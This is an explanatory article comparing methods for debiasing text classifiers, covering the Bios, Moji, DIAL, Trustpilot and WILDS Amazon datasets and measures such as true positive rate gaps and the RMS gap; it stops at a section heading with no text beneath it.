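# Comparing debiasing methods for text classifiers across tasks and unfamiliar text

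## What debiasing a text classifier means and what a comparison involves

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into predefined classes. It can flag comments as toxic or harmless, mark customer reviews as positive or negative, or match professional biographies to occupations. Errors often fall unevenly across groups of people. For example, a classifier may recognize male surgeons more often than female ones, or misread cheerful tweets more often when the author writes in African American English. Debiasing is any change to the training data, the training procedure or the finished model that is meant to bring the groups' error rates closer together. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, compared eight widely used debiasing methods across several tasks and found no single best one.

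Most classifiers in this literature have two parts. An encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a prediction layer turns the representation into a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, write this as *h*(Enc(*x*)), where *h* is the prediction layer, typically one simple neural network layer. The encoder is usually a pre-trained language model such as BERT, which was trained on large amounts of unlabelled text before being adapted to the task. Some debiasing methods work only on the representation. More recently, practitioners have also begun to skip the separate prediction layer by prompting a large language model with the text and taking its answer as the class.

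To compare methods, researchers need labelled examples that each contain a text *x*, its correct class *y* and its group *z*. A group is the set of texts that share one value of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender, age or dialect that should not affect how well the classifier works for a person. A few methods can train without *z*, but researchers still need it to measure the result.

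### A surgeon taken for a nurse

For example, a classifier might predict "nurse" from a surgeon's web biography after the sentence that names her job is removed. The remaining text, *x*, mentions patients, a hospital and a medical degree, and contains "she" half a dozen times. Here *y* is "surgeon" and *z* is "female".

Ordinary training encourages a classifier to use associations between class and group. In the training portion of Bios, a dataset of web biographies with 28 occupations, Han and colleagues count 12,316 nurses, of whom 11,189 are women, and 8,829 surgeons, of whom 1,308 are women. If a classifier had narrowed a biography down to those two jobs and had only the pronoun to distinguish them, guessing "nurse" for every "she" would be correct about 90% of the time. Training favors whatever reduces errors, so the model learns this association along with the medical vocabulary.

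De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), who built the dataset, tested this directly in *Bias in Bios* by removing first names, swapping gendered words such as "she" and "he", and running their classifiers again. Between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier, although the career details were the same. They illustrate such an error with the female surgeon who is classified as a nurse until her pronouns are changed. In their results for the simplest classifier, which uses only the words that occur in a text, "professor" and "physician" were more common wrong answers for female surgeons than "nurse". On the unaltered texts, that classifier recognized 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it classified correctly, so a recruiter who relied on it would start from a pool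 even more male than the original.

Deleting the gender words shrank the gaps and left accuracy roughly unchanged, but large gaps remained for some occupations. A second classifier could still use words like "husband" and "mother" to guess the subject's gender from the scrubbed text 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, on a sample where chance would give 50%. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, had already explained that ignoring a protected attribute achieves little because other features tend to encode it redundantly. Some of the remaining signal may be legitimate information about the job. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that men and women in the same occupation may specialize differently, as well as present themselves differently.

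### Author, subject or mention

The surgeon's group matters here because the text is about her. A classifier can also treat people differently based on the group the writer belongs to, or change its prediction because the text merely mentions a group. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) draws a related distinction for gender, between the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the person speaking.

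A classifier can be biased about a text's author even when the text contains no pronouns or names. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *The Authors Matter*, give the example of two cheerful messages that are almost identical, except that one uses "Yup" and "goin" and the other uses "Yes" and "going". Their classifier labelled the "Yup" version negative. To see where such errors come from, they trained a neural network on tweets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples and equal numbers of white and Black authors. Positive tweets outnumbered negative ones four to one among the white authors, and the ratio was reversed among the Black authors. The trained network mislabelled 21% of the positive tweets by white authors and 63% of those by Black authors. The mechanism is the same as in the surgeon example, but with dialect instead of pronouns.

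A classifier can also be biased by the identities a text mentions, regardless of who wrote it. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) tested a toxicity classifier on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, generated by inserting 50 identity terms into templates. The classifier tended to give high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that contained "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual".

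Occupation prediction tests bias about the person described. Han and colleagues call the gender label in Bios the author's, but it is safer to read it as the subject's, because De-Arteaga and colleagues took it from pronouns, which refer to the subject no matter who wrote the biography. They also say they cannot be sure that the subjects wrote their own biographies. Twitter sentiment, as tested on the Moji dataset, concerns the author, but *Balancing out Bias* (2021) explains that the group label comes from the tweet's language, not from anything the author declared. Strictly, Moji tests whether a classifier works equally well on two dialects. Review tasks also concern the author. For instance, Dinan and colleagues label Yelp reviews by the gender of the reviewer, while they label Wikipedia biographies by the gender of the subject. None of these tasks tests bias triggered by mention, which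 researchers mostly study in toxicity detection.

This affects which remedies can carry over from one task to another. Swapping one identity term for another in the training text is a natural remedy for bias triggered by the mention of an identity, and swapping pronouns deals with part of the problem in biographies. But Liu and colleagues point out that a tweet whose dialect shows throughout its spelling and grammar has no identity term to swap.

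### What counts as fair

The usual target in these comparisons is equal opportunity, which means that the classifier recognizes the same share of the texts that truly belong to a class in every group. For example, it should identify female surgeons as surgeons as often as it does male surgeons. Demographic parity instead requires the classifier to assign a class to the same share of each group, regardless of the true labels. Even a perfect classifier would fail this test if a larger share of men than women were surgeons. Equalized odds requires equal opportunity and also that texts from outside the class are mistakenly assigned to it at the same rate in every group.

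Hardt and colleagues defined equal opportunity for yes-or-no decisions with one desirable outcome, such as getting a loan. To apply it to a classifier that chooses among 28 occupations, researchers treat each occupation in turn as "yes" and all the others as "no". This produces 28 gaps, and researchers then have to decide how to combine them.

A classifier can satisfy all of these criteria and still be inaccurate, for example by answering "professor" to every biography. Less extreme cases occur in practice. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) prompted 16 open language models, none larger than 9 billion parameters, to name the occupation in 30,000 Bios biographies, and measured how much the predicted occupations of men and women differed, a demographic parity measure. SmolLM2-1.7B had a gap of 13.3% and an accuracy of 28.7%, while Qwen2.5-0.5B had a gap of 28.3% and an accuracy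 of 47.1%. It would be odd to call SmolLM2-1.7B the better model on that evidence, particularly as men and women in the data do hold different jobs. Comparisons therefore need to measure performance as well as fairness.

Hardt and colleagues prove a further limit of every criterion of this type. The criteria depend only on how often each combination of true class, predicted class and group occurs, so situations with quite different causes can produce the same counts. A gap caused by the classifier relying on pronouns can look identical to one caused by female and male surgeons doing somewhat different work.

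### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Researchers commonly split one collection of text into parts, then train a classifier on some and test it on the rest. The test text is then in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same source as the training text. Out-of-distribution text comes from a different source, period, topic or set of authors. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (2022) illustrates the difference with a program that predicts reoffending using data from one Florida county. New defendants from that county are in-distribution, while defendants from another state are out-of-distribution.

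Two things can change between training and test, and it helps to write them separately:

P(*x*, *y*, *z*) = P(*y*, *z*) × P(*x* | *y*, *z*)

P(*y*, *z*) is the mix of classes and groups, for example what share of the biographies are of female surgeons. P(*x* | *y*, *z*) is the language, for example how those biographies are worded. Han and colleagues change only the mix when they resample the Bios training data so that women make up 50% or 10% of the nurses instead of about 90%. Moving a classifier from tweets to product reviews changes the language and very likely the mix too.

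*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models on data that differ from their training data, uses a similar division. It calls the problem subpopulation shift when the test data come from domains seen in training but in different proportions, and domain generalization when the domains are new. In its Amazon reviews dataset, each reviewer is a domain. The paper also notes that real cases do not always fit just one category, since a domain may be present in the training data but very rare.

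The two changes are worth separating because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Giving more weight to the few female surgeons in the training data corrects an imbalance, but there is no particular reason to expect it to help the classifier handle unfamiliar vocabulary. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) argue that in medicine, too, a remedy's success depends strongly on the structure of the shift. Some of the real shifts they examined were more complex than the literature often assumes.

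Pre-trained encoders make it hard to know whether a text is unfamiliar. A text that is new to the classifier may have been in the encoder's training data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) reports that a growing share of studies claim to test generalization without considering how their test data relate to the data the model was trained on at each stage. It suggests that the main cause is probably the use of very large training corpora, which are often not public. Often we can safely say only that a test text differs from the labelled examples.

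### The choices behind a ranking

Anyone who compares debiasing methods has to choose the data, the methods to include, a performance measure, a fairness measure, a rule for picking one model from each method, and the text to test on. Any of these choices can change which method comes out best, and there is no agreed way to make them. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications, all concerned at least partly with tabular data, because it was unclear which measures, datasets and existing methods should be used to evaluate a new method.

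A comparison starts with the choice of data, which can affect which method does best. In one test on Moji, a dataset of tweets, Han and colleagues varied how strongly sentiment and dialect went together in the training data, while keeping happy and sad tweets equally common. INLP, a method that removes group information from the representation by repeated projection, did poorly. Its results shifted as the link between sentiment and dialect changed, as did those of the undebiased baseline (the same classifier with ordinary training), while the other debiasing methods held fairly steady. Yet INLP did best when the task was to predict how positive a Facebook post is on a scale from 1 to 9. Han and colleagues guess that a simple linear method suits a small dataset, where the deeper methods appear to overfit.

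A new debiasing method looks good in a comparison that leaves out strong rivals or tunes them badly. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) reran a set of published methods in *fairlib*, a software library with 14 debiasing methods, and improved on the originally reported results by tuning more systematically. Some published methods may therefore have outperformed their rivals partly because the rivals were badly tuned.

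The performance measure matters because classes differ so much in size. Bios contains biographies of 118,400 professors and 1,406 rappers. Overall accuracy gives every biography equal weight, so errors on rappers barely affect it. A method that classifies rare occupations better but professors slightly worse can have lower overall accuracy than another method and still score higher on a measure that gives each occupation equal weight.

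Debiasing can improve a model on one fairness measure and make it worse on another. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports results for a debiasing method called DDP, applied to Llama 3.1 on a reduced version of Bios. The overall difference in true positive rate between men and women fell from 6.05 points in the unmodified model to 5.72 with DDP. But the RMS gap, which combines the gaps within each occupation and gives the large ones more weight, rose from 28.50 to 30.41. *FairRF* (2026) compared debiasing methods for conventional classifiers such as logistic regression and random forests, and found that the leading method changed with the fairness measure. Under one measure, no method clearly led.

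Comparing methods requires a rule for picking a model from each one, which is easy to overlook. Most methods have a strength setting, and turning it up generally makes the model fairer but less accurate, so each method produces a range of models and the researcher must pick one. In *Fair Enough*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) applied seven such rules to four methods on Bios and scored the chosen models by their distance from perfect accuracy and fairness. Each method came first under at least one rule. INLP came first when they picked each method's most accurate model, but last by a wide margin when they picked the fairest.

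Finally, a result can depend on which examples are used for testing, even when they come from the same source as the training data. *Debiasing classifiers* (2020) repeated the same debiasing on 100 different training and test splits of a dataset, such as the Adult income records. An improvement on one split could vanish entirely on another, so a narrow win on a single test set may be due to chance.

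## The datasets: biographies, tweets and customer reviews

Most comparisons of debiasing methods use Bios, Moji or both. Customer reviews appear less often, typically in work on privacy or on unfamiliar text. Researchers built all these datasets from existing text, rather than recruiting people to write something and asking who they were. They worked out the classes and groups from information that came with the text, such as a job title, a pronoun, an emoji, a map location or a user profile. Each of these shortcuts misses something, which limits the conclusions a comparison can support.

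### Bios

De-Arteaga and colleagues built Bios from sixteen snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, dating from 2014 to 2018. They looked for English lines that begin with two capitalized words, as a name would, followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title from the US government's list of occupations. The 28 most frequent occupations became the classes, after a few were merged (an economics professor, for instance, counts as a professor). They took the label from the opening sentence and then removed that sentence, so the classifier must infer the job from the rest. The median biography has 72 tokens, which are roughly words and punctuation marks, and the longest has 194.

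Each label is the occupation given for a person on one web page, and some people have more than one job. De-Arteaga and colleagues treated two biographies as duplicates only if both the name and the occupation matched. Someone described as a poet on one page and a professor on another could therefore be in the data twice, with different labels, and a classifier that predicted "professor" both times would get one of the biographies wrong.

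The gender labels in Bios come from the pronouns in each biography. The researchers think these labels probably match how the subjects identify, because people commonly write such biographies about themselves in the third person. They also acknowledge that a binary label erases people who do not fit it. Someone whose biography uses "they" belongs to neither group, so researchers cannot use Bios to test how a classifier treats that person. Bios also has no labels for race or age.

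The original dataset has 397,340 biographies, which the researchers divided into 258,370 for training, 39,635 for validation (choosing a model's settings) and 99,335 for testing, with the same proportions of occupations in each part. They published code that rebuilds the dataset, but web pages disappear, so later copies vary slightly in size. *Null It Out* (2020), the paper that introduced INLP, used 393,423 biographies. Han and colleagues used about 257,000 for training, 40,000 for validation and 99,000 for testing. Differences of around 1% are unlikely to change which method performs best.

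Some versions differ more from the original. *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks* (2022) drew its own random split and repeated biographies of the less common gender in each occupation until the training set had as many women as men in every occupation, so a baseline trained on that version is already partly debiased. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 99.9 out of 100 for an ordinary BERT classifier on Bios, whereas the undebiased baseline of Shen and colleagues is right 82% of the time. Differences in training may explain part of the gap, but a near-perfect score is hard to believe on this task. Perhaps the job title was still visible in the text.

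The training data are skewed in two ways: some occupations are much larger than others, and most have an uneven mix of men and women. These are Han and colleagues' counts for four of the occupations:

| Occupation | Training biographies | Of women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 12,316 | 11,189 | 90.8% |
| Professor | 76,748 | 34,618 | 45.1% |
| Surgeon | 8,829 | 1,308 | 14.8% |
| Rapper | 911 | 88 | 9.7% |

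Professors make up 30% of the training set. The smallest groups by occupation and gender are female rappers (88) and female DJs (136). Among men, the smallest groups are yoga teachers (166) and paralegals (173).

Such small groups make the measured gaps unreliable. If the test set has the same proportions as the training set, it contains about 34 female rappers, and one biography moves their measured true positive rate (TPR, the share the classifier recognizes) by 3 percentage points. With a true rate of 70%, chance alone would typically shift the measurement by about 8 points in either direction. The RMS gap weights all occupations equally, so noise in the rapper gap affects it as much as noise in the professor gap would.

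### The original experiment on Bios

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three classifiers: the simple word-based one described earlier, one that averaged pre-trained numerical representations of the words, and a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in order. They trained each on the full text and again after deleting the subject's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs". For every occupation, they then subtracted the men's TPR from the women's.

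The classifiers tended to recognize women less often than men in occupations with few women, and the reverse in occupations with few men. When names and pronouns were left in the text, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its TPR gap was 0.85 for the simplest classifier, 0.86 for the averaged representations and 0.82 for the neural network.

A classifier like this makes an imbalance worse, as De-Arteaga and colleagues prove with Bayes' theorem. If π is the share of women in an occupation, the share of women among the people whom the classifier correctly recognizes is

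π × TPR(women) / [π × TPR(women) + (1 − π) × TPR(men)]

which is smaller than π whenever the women's TPR is lower than the men's. For surgeons, the rates given earlier produce the fall from 14.6% to 11.6%. If a second classifier with the same rates then screened only the surgeons that the first had found, about 9% of those left would be women. The researchers also simulated ten rounds of this, letting the gap change with the share of women, and the imbalances kept growing.

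Deleting the names and pronouns weakened the pattern, but the correlations were still 0.74, 0.71 and 0.74. The classifier mentioned earlier, which predicted gender from the scrubbed text, learned from 1,000 men and 1,000 women in each of 21 occupations, so it could not predict gender from occupation alone. Men's and women's biographies must therefore differ within occupations.

The neural network gives each word a weight that indicates how much it contributes to the prediction. After the deletions, the word "women" received more weight in every occupation, which suggests that the network was using it as a substitute for the missing pronouns. But the word also received some weight in occupations with little or no TPR gap. A classifier can evidently use gender information without producing a gap, which is a reason to be careful with debiasing methods that aim only to remove that information.

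### Moji

The tweets in Moji come from a corpus that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) collected for *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, a study of African American English (AAE) online. They started with public tweets from 2013 that carried US coordinates and looked up the census area each came from. These areas typically have 600 to 3,000 residents. For each user, they averaged the share of residents in each of four groups (non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian) over all the places the user tweeted from. After they dropped retweets, tweets with links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users remained.

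A neighborhood is only a rough guide to how somebody writes, so Blodgett and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the words. The model works as follows:

1. Each of the four demographic categories has its own word frequencies, which the model learns from the data.
2. Each tweet has its own mix of the four categories. The mix tends to resemble the author's neighborhood figures but can depart from them.
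3. Each word in the tweet comes from one category in that mix.

The fitted model estimates the proportion of African American language in each tweet. A tweet in standard wording from a mostly Black neighborhood can get a low estimate, and one person's tweets can get quite different estimates.

The scores reflect a real dialect. Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings that earlier research had linked to AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't". Thirty of them were at least as common in the model's African American category as elsewhere. Three grammatical constructions, including the habitual "be" in "I be tripping", were 9 to 14 times as common in tweets by users with high African American scores as in tweets by users with high white scores.

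Blodgett and colleagues point out that not all African Americans speak AAE and that not everyone who speaks it is African American. They prefer to treat the neighborhood figures as a rough proxy rather than as the probability that an author belongs to a given race. Yet papers that use the tweets often call the label "race" or "ethnicity". The two groups in Moji are groups of tweets, and the same author could have tweets in both. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reduces this problem by averaging the scores over all of a user's tweets and keeping only users with an average of at least 0.80. This method groups people instead of tweets, but it still leaves out Black authors who mostly write in standard English.

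Elazar and Goldberg (2018) later added sentiment labels in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They selected tweets with emojis that they considered positive or negative, discarded tweets with both kinds, and deleted the emojis from the text. They kept only tweets whose dialect label had a confidence above 80%. This cutoff makes the dialects unusually easy to tell apart, and Elazar and Goldberg describe the data as an extreme case. The cutoff also favors short tweets. In Blodgett and colleagues' data, tweets averaged 9.4 tokens overall but 7.1 when the African American score was above 0.9. The grammatical constructions were most common at scores between 0.7 and 0.8, just below the cutoff.

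An emoji is a noisy sign of sentiment. When Elazar and Goldberg read their classifier's mistakes, they found many tweets that were ambiguous without the emoji. One was "I can't take Amanda seriously", which the classifier marked as negative although its emoji counted as positive. This noise may partly explain why the undebiased classifier in *Null It Out* reached only 76% accuracy on these tweets, even when sentiment and dialect were unrelated in the data. Elazar and Goldberg also note that some emoji use correlates strongly with demographic attributes. If writers of the two dialects use the same emoji differently, the labels will be wrong more often for one group, and a TPR gap will partly reflect those errors.

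The version that researchers now call Moji has 100,000 tweets for training, 8,000 for validation and 8,000 for testing. Researchers chose the training tweets to produce this mix:

| | AAE | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 40% | 10% |
| Sad | 10% | 40% |

Half of the tweets are happy and half are in AAE, but dialect and sentiment are correlated in the training data. A classifier that labelled all AAE tweets "happy" and the rest "sad" would be right 80% of the time on that data. The validation and test sets contain equal numbers of all four combinations of dialect and sentiment, so the same classifier would be right only 50% of the time on them.

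This design makes Moji a clean test because the cause of the bias is known and each combination has about 2,000 test tweets, so the measured rates are far more precise than those for rappers in Bios. But nobody has shown that happy tweets really are four times as likely to be in AAE as in standard English, and even the direction of the skew is arbitrary. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues described earlier, the skew ran the other way, and the network misclassified positive tweets by Black authors. A classifier trained on Moji tends instead to classify sad AAE tweets as happy.

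Moji's balanced test set also favors debiasing in a way that real use might not. Dialect is useless for prediction in that test set, so a method that stops the classifier from relying on it will usually gain accuracy. The Bios test set has the same skew as the training set, so pronouns still help predict occupation, and a method that hides them removes some useful information.

### DIAL, the same tweets under another name

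Many papers use the name DIAL, short for "dialectal tweets", for data taken from the same corpus, but not always for the same dataset. The reported size of the corpus also varies. The full corpus has 59.2 million tweets, but *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, gives about 8 million. That matches the combined size of the two sets that Blogett and colleagues extracted from users with very high scores, 830,000 African American tweets and 7.3 million white tweets.

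Elazar and Goldberg's main version has 166,000 training tweets and 10,000 for development, with all combinations of class and dialect equally common. The task is either to classify sentiment or to decide whether a tweet originally mentioned another user. *Learning Disentangled Textual Representations via Statistical Measures of Similarity* (2022) also uses balanced data, with a choice of the same two tasks. In balanced data, dialect doesn't help predict the class, so a classifier is unlikely to learn the kind of bias that Moji produces. These papers mostly measure leakage instead, meaning how well a separate classifier can recover the dialect from the representation. After Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder on balanced sentiment data, a second network could still identify the dialect from its representations 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

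Other versions of DIAL are skewed. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* varies the AAE share of happy tweets from 50% to 80%, and that of sad tweets from 50% to 20%. At 80%, its mix is the same as Moji's. *Null It Out* varies the mix over the same range. Both papers start from DeepMoji, an encoder trained to predict emojis in 1.2 billion tweets. Yet as the skew grows from 50% to 80%, the accuracy of the classifier without debiasing rises from 76% to 84% in *Null It Out* and falls from 75.5% to 71.9% in the other paper. The most likely explanation is that the test tweets in *Null It Out* were skewed like the training tweets, so guessing from dialect improved accuracy. Comparing two results on DIAL therefore requires knowing the task, the training mix and the test mix.

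### Trustpilot

Trustpilot is a Danish website where customers review companies and give them one to five stars. Hovy, Johannsen and Søgaard used review sites in *User review sites as a resource for large-scale sociolinguistic studies* because social media provide a lot of text but usually little reliable information about who wrote it. Trustpilot users can state their gender, birth year and location in their profiles.

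Most users leave out some of this information. Hovy (2015), in *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, counted 3.8 million users in Britain, France, Denmark, the United States and Germany. All three attributes were available for 16% of the Danish users, 1% of the French and 4% in each of the other countries. By these figures, Danes make up about half of the users with complete information. People who fill in their profiles may also write differently from those who do not, and there is no way to check this from the data.

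Some of the gender labels are guesses, although these attributes are usually described as self-reported. When a user had not stated a gender, Hovy guessed it from the first name, provided that at least 95% of the users with that name in that language had the same gender. Later papers that use the same data may include some of these guesses. For age, Hovy compared people under 35 with people over 45 and left out everyone in between, partly to get groups of similar size. *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations* (Li, Baldwin and Cohn, 2018) and *A Novel Information-Theoretic Objective to Disentangle Representations for Fair Classification* (2023) use the same two age groups, so none of these experiments can detect a classifier that works badly for people aged 35 to 45.

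Researchers also convert star ratings into classes differently. Hovy treated one star as negative, three as neutral and five as positive, dropped reviews with two or four stars, and used equal numbers of each class. Li and colleagues kept all five ratings as separate classes, which makes the task harder because even a person may struggle to tell a four-star review from a five-star one. Hovy's classifiers averaged an F1 score of about 62, while the undebiased baseline of Li and colleagues scored 40. Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of classes, though the classifiers also differ.

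Negative reviews are scarce on Trustpilot, so using equal numbers of each class means discarding most of the positive ones. Balancing the classes also removes a small but real link between class and group. Hovy found that women and people over 45 give more positive ratings than men and people under 35, and he balanced the classes to keep this difference out of his experiment. A company that ran a sentiment classifier on its own unbalanced reviews would still encounter the link.

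Men and women also reviewed different things. The most common category was computers and accessories among men and pets among women. If a classifier recognizes women's positive reviews less often than men's, the reason could be how women write, or that the classifier handles reviews of pet shops badly.

Li and colleagues used an automatic language identifier, langid.py, to keep only reviews classified as English with a confidence above 0.9, then sampled 10,000 from each of the five countries. The "German" group therefore consists of people in Germany who reviewed a company in English, and they are unlikely to be typical German customers. The filter may also be biased. When Blodgett and colleagues ran langid.py on their tweets, it labelled 13.2% of those by users with high African American scores as non-English, compared with 7.6% for users with high white scores. They checked 300 tweets that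 langid.py or Twitter's own identifier had rejected, and only three were clearly in another language. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with reviews, but such a filter could remove one group's most distinctive writing before any debiasing begins.

### Amazon reviews in WILDS

The task in the Amazon dataset from WILDS, the collection by Koh and colleagues, is also to predict a rating from one to five stars. None of the reviewers in the main test set appear in the training set, so the test measures how well a classifier handles unfamiliar writers. The dataset has no demographic labels, such as gender, age or dialect, and Koh and colleagues treat each reviewer as a separate group.

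Their main measure is the 10th-percentile accuracy. They compute the classifier's accuracy separately for each test reviewer, rank the reviewers from worst to best, and take the accuracy a tenth of the way up the list. With 1,000 test reviewers, it would be roughly the accuracy for the 100th from the bottom. A classifier can have a high average accuracy and still score poorly on this measure if it fails badly for a minority of reviewers.

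The 10th-percentile accuracy would fall below the average even if the classifier were equally reliable for every reviewer. If each reviewer had 75 test reviews and the classifier had a 70% chance of getting any of them right, luck alone would put the 10th percentile at about 63%. Accuracy also depends on the ratings a reviewer gives. If the classifier recognizes five-star reviews better than three-star ones, it will be less accurate for people who often give three stars, however they write.

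A method could improve either the 10th-percentile accuracy or the gap between men and women without changing the other much. Many debiasing methods need a group label during training. On this dataset they could only use the reviewer's identity, and none of the training reviewers appear in the test set.

### What each dataset can test

| Dataset | Class | Group | Can test | Cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
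| Bios | 28 occupations, from the job title | Gender of the subject, from pronouns | Gaps across many unequal classes with a naturally occurring skew | Non-binary people, race or age; precise gaps in rare occupations |
| Moji | Happy or sad, from emojis | Dialect of the tweet, from a statistical model | Whether a method can undo a strong, known link between class and group | Treatment of Black authors as such; a naturally occurring skew |
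| DIAL, balanced versions | Sentiment, or whether the tweet mentions a user | Same as Moji | Leakage of dialect when it is unrelated to the class | Bias that a classifier learns from a skewed mix |
| Trustpilot | Star ratings as three or five classes | Gender, age and location, from profiles and some first names | Several attributes of the same authors, in several languages | People between the two age groups; users with empty profiles |
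| Amazon reviews in WILDS | One to five stars | None, only individual reviewers | Accuracy for unfamiliar reviewers, including those the classifier serves worst | Gaps between demographic groups |

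## Measuring predictive performance and fairness

A test on any labelled dataset with groups produces a table with one row per class and one column per group. Each entry is a true positive rate:

TPR(*c*, *g*) = P(*ŷ* = *c* | *y* = *c*, *z* = *g*)

where *ŷ* is the predicted class. For surgeons and women, this is the share of female surgeons whom the classifier recognizes as surgeons. The table below has six of the 28 rows for Bios, in percent. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023) report these rates in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models* for their undebiased baseline, a simple linear classifier.

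| Occupation | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| Physician | 95.2 | 78.5 |
| Nurse | 80.5 | 70.4 |
| Surgeon | 36.1 | 62.4 |
| Model | 81.4 | 42.7 |
| Paralegal | 35.3 | 6.5 |

Researchers can calculate accuracy and all the gaps in true positive rate from the full table and the number of biographies behind each entry, *n*(*c*, *g*). Other measures also depend on which wrong answers the classifier gave. For those, researchers need a confusion matrix for each group, which counts how often each true class received each prediction. In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues suggest publishing these matrices so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer. For Bios with two genders, the matrices contain 2 × 28² = 1,568 numbers.

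### Accuracy and its alternatives

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct:

accuracy = Σ *n*(*c*, *g*) × TPR(*c*, *g*) / *N*

where the sum runs over every class and group, and *N* is the total number of texts. Large classes therefore dominate it. Going by the counts in *Balancing the Scales* (2024), the ten smallest occupations in Bios account for only 5.4% of the biographies, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and still reach an accuracy of 94.6%. A classifier that always answered "professor" would be right about 30% of the time while failing completely in 27 occupations. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) give a starker example in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*: if fewer than 1% of people have a certain cancer, a test that never detects it is more than 99% accurate.

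Macro-averaged F1 gives every class equal weight. For each class, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the true positive rate for both groups together. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The macro average is the mean of the F1 scores over all classes. A classifier that always predicts "professor" has an F1 of about 0.46 for professors and 0 for every other occupation, which gives a macro average of less than 0.02. The ten smallest occupations carry 36% of the weight in this average rather than 5.4%. This makes failures on rare occupations visible, but it also makes the score depend more on occupations with few test biographies.

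Researchers can also calculate accuracy for each group and report the lowest as the worst-group accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' baseline is right for 80.6% of women and 78.7% of men, so its worst-group accuracy is 78.7%. Some researchers instead treat every combination of class and group as a separate group. The worst-group accuracy is then the lowest true positive rate in the table, which is 6.5% for male paralegals. Researchers who report worst-group accuracy need to state which definition they are using.

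### From 28 gaps to one number

For each class, the TPR gap is

Gap(*c*) = TPR(*c*, women) − TPR(*c*, men)

and equal opportunity requires every gap to be zero. To compare classifiers on Bios, researchers usually combine the 28 gaps into the RMS gap, where *C* is the number of classes:

RMS gap = √[(1/*C*) × Σ Gap(*c*)²]

*What's in a Name?* (2019) used this formula on Bios because the researchers most wanted to reduce the large gaps. They also reported the largest gap to show the worst case.

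Suppose a classifier has gaps of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.03 in three occupations. The mean gap is 0.33 / 3 = 0.11. The squares are 0.0025, 0.0625 and 0.0009, with a mean of about 0.022, so the RMS gap is about 0.15. The largest gap is 0.25. Suppose a second classifier has a gap of 0.13 in all three occupations, so all three measures are 0.13. The first classifier is fairer by the mean, but the second is fairer by the other two measures. Which is better depends on whether we judge one severe gap to be worse than several moderate ones.

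Han and colleagues describe such summaries as a calculation in two steps:

1. Within each class, combine the results of the groups into one number.
2. Combine those numbers across the classes.

They do it in this order because averaging over classes first would mostly measure how well the classifier handles rare classes. Both steps can use the generalized mean, which for *n* positive numbers *v* is

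M_*p* = [(1/*n*) × Σ *v*^*p*]^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* sets how much large values count. The result is the ordinary mean when *p* = 1 and the root mean square when *p* = 2. It approaches the largest value as *p* increases without limit, and the smallest as *p* decreases without limit. A higher *p* emphasizes the worst classes more when averaging gaps, where large values are bad, and a negative *p* does the same when averaging true positive rates, where small values are bad. A competition on toxic comments used *p* = −5 to emphasize the groups that a classifier served worst.

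The first step can use the rates themselves, their differences or their ratios, and this choice can change which occupations look biased. Zhu and colleagues' baseline recognizes 20% of female chiropractors and 28% of male ones. The ratio of these rates is 0.71, which fails the "80% rule", a common standard that requires at least 0.8. The rates for male and female physicians have a ratio of 0.82 and pass, although the difference between them is twice as large as for chiropractors. Yet the same classifier misses male physicians 4.5 times as often as female ones, so a ratio of error rates would make physicians look like a serious problem. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) shows that differences and ratios of error rates can rank the same classifiers differently. Differences are generally easier to interpret, especially when a paper leaves out the underlying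 rates.

Given all these options, Han and colleagues ask papers to report five things:

- how many texts the dataset has for each combination of class and group
- the underlying measure, such as the true positive rate
- whether the comparison uses rates, differences or ratios
- how the paper combines groups, and why
- how it combines classes, and why

### Why published figures may not be comparable

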